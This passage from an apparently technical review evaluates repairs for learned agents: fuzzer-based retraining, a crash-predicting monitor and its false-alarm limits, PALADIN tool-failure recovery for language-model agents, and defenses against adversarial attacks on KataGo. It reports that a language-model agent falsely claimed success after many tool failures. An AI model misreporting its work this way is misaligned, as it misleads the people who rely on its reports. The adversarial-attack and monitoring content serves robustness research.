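For each fuzzer, the researchers mixed 90,000 time steps from the agent's original training with 10,000 from runs that ended in a crash. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be sampled, so crash steps made up about 53% of what the agent trained on. After 50,000 updates, they ran all the fuzzers again for 12 hours each. They also tested the agent from 1,000 random start states, 16 of which had led to failure before retraining.

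The table shows how the number of crashes changed after retraining. "New failures" are random start states that the agent had handled before.

| Source of the crashes used for retraining | Found by the same method | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz | Failures from 1,000 random starts | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −24% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% | 13 | 9 |
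| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | +31% | 19 | 15 |

Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes appeared to work best when QDFuzz repeated the search, but random testing and MDPFuzz found more crashes than before retraining. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced failures under all six methods, by 2% to 80%. SeqDivFuzz had found just 85 crashes, so variety may matter more than quantity, though one task is weak evidence for that.

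In tests from random start states, retraining seems mostly to have replaced old failures with new ones. In each case it fixed 10 to 14 of the original 16 failures but created 9 to 20 others. Some of this could be chance if the simulator does not repeat runs exactly, a problem Mehta and colleagues had when they tested a two-legged walker. The totals are also too small to show reliably which retrained agents became safer in ordinary use.

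Kang and colleagues also used the crashes to train a monitor that predicts a crash from 25 time steps of the agent's behavior, without changing the agent. Its accuracy was at least 93% even on crashes from fuzzers it had not trained on, and it usually gave false alarms in less than 1% of safe runs. But 30% of the runs in the test data ended in a crash. If only 1.6% did, as in the random tests, about 38% of the warnings would be false even if the monitor detected every crash and had a 1% false-alarm rate. For runs that crashed, the monitor was given the last 25 steps before the crash, so its warning may come too late to prevent it.

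### Teaching language-model agents to recover

PALADIN, the method of Vuddanti and colleagues, trains language-model agents on tool failures. The researchers added failures to existing records of tool use and had GPT-5 rewrite each record from the point of failure so that it included a recovery. This produced more than 50,000 training examples. The training loss is

L = L_SFT + λ × L_rec

L_SFT is the ordinary loss for imitating the whole record. L_rec covers only the text after a "Recovery:" label, so a larger λ puts more weight on the recovery steps.

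The finished agent can also consult a list of more than 55 example failures. When it detects an error, it looks up the most similar example and follows the advice, such as waiting and retrying after a server error, or stopping and reporting a missing permission.

The table shows the share of failures that each of four models recovered from. CRITIC, which has a second model check each tool call, was the strongest alternative for all four. The researchers' version of CRITIC could also look up recovery actions, but only 70% of the time.

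| Model | No special training | CRITIC | PALADIN | PALADIN without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 79.8% | 48.6% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 96.1% | 81.2% |

Training clearly helped, since all four models recovered far more often than before, even without the list. But without the list they did worse than CRITIC, so PALADIN's lead depends on looking up advice.

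GPT-5 wrote the recoveries for training, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results. The agents may therefore have learned to recover in ways that GPT-5 rates highly, and these recoveries might work less well with real tools.

The evidence on unseen failures is weak. Vuddanti and colleagues describe a separate test with errors that were not on the list, and report that the agents still recovered from more than 79% of them. But the recovery rates for this test match those of the main test to the first decimal place for all four models, and most of the other figures match too. Two different sets of failures would be very unlikely to produce such similar results. The figures may come from the main test, in which case they are not evidence about new kinds of failure.

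PALADIN also fails to prevent some of the most harmful errors. Even after training, Llama-3.1-8B falsely reported success after 19% of failures, down from 82%. The list doesn't help when a result looks normal but is incomplete, because the agent consults it only after detecting an error.

### Costs and side effects

| Repair | Cost | How it held up | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding KataGo's early passes | A small change to the code | Stopped the pass attack, but a new adversary won by creating seki | Sometimes forces a losing move |
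| Starting some games from ring positions | Perhaps 55 GPU-days, plus work by hand | A new adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits | No apparent loss of strength |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 282 GPU-days for KataGo and 5,114 for the adversaries | The last adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits | Lost 66% of games to the original network |
| Transformer network | 563 GPU-days | A retrained adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits | Weaker than KataGo's usual networks for the same computation |
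| Retraining on fuzzed failures | 12 hours of fuzzing and 50,000 updates | Between 80% fewer and 48% more crashes, depending on the fuzzers | New failures from 0.9% to 2% of random starts |
| PALADIN | Over 50,000 training examples | No test against an adversary | Up to about one extra step per task |

The figure of 55 GPU-days is a rough estimate, calculated as 0.3% of the about 18,400 GPU-days that KataGo's training used between December 2022 and May 2024. Since the rest of the training continued as usual, this repair posed little risk to KataGo's strength in ordinary games.

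Written rules are the easiest repair, and they work best when a short calculation gives the exact answer, as with KataGo's code for ladders. It is much harder to write a rule for whether a ring of stones survives, because that depends on the fighting around it.
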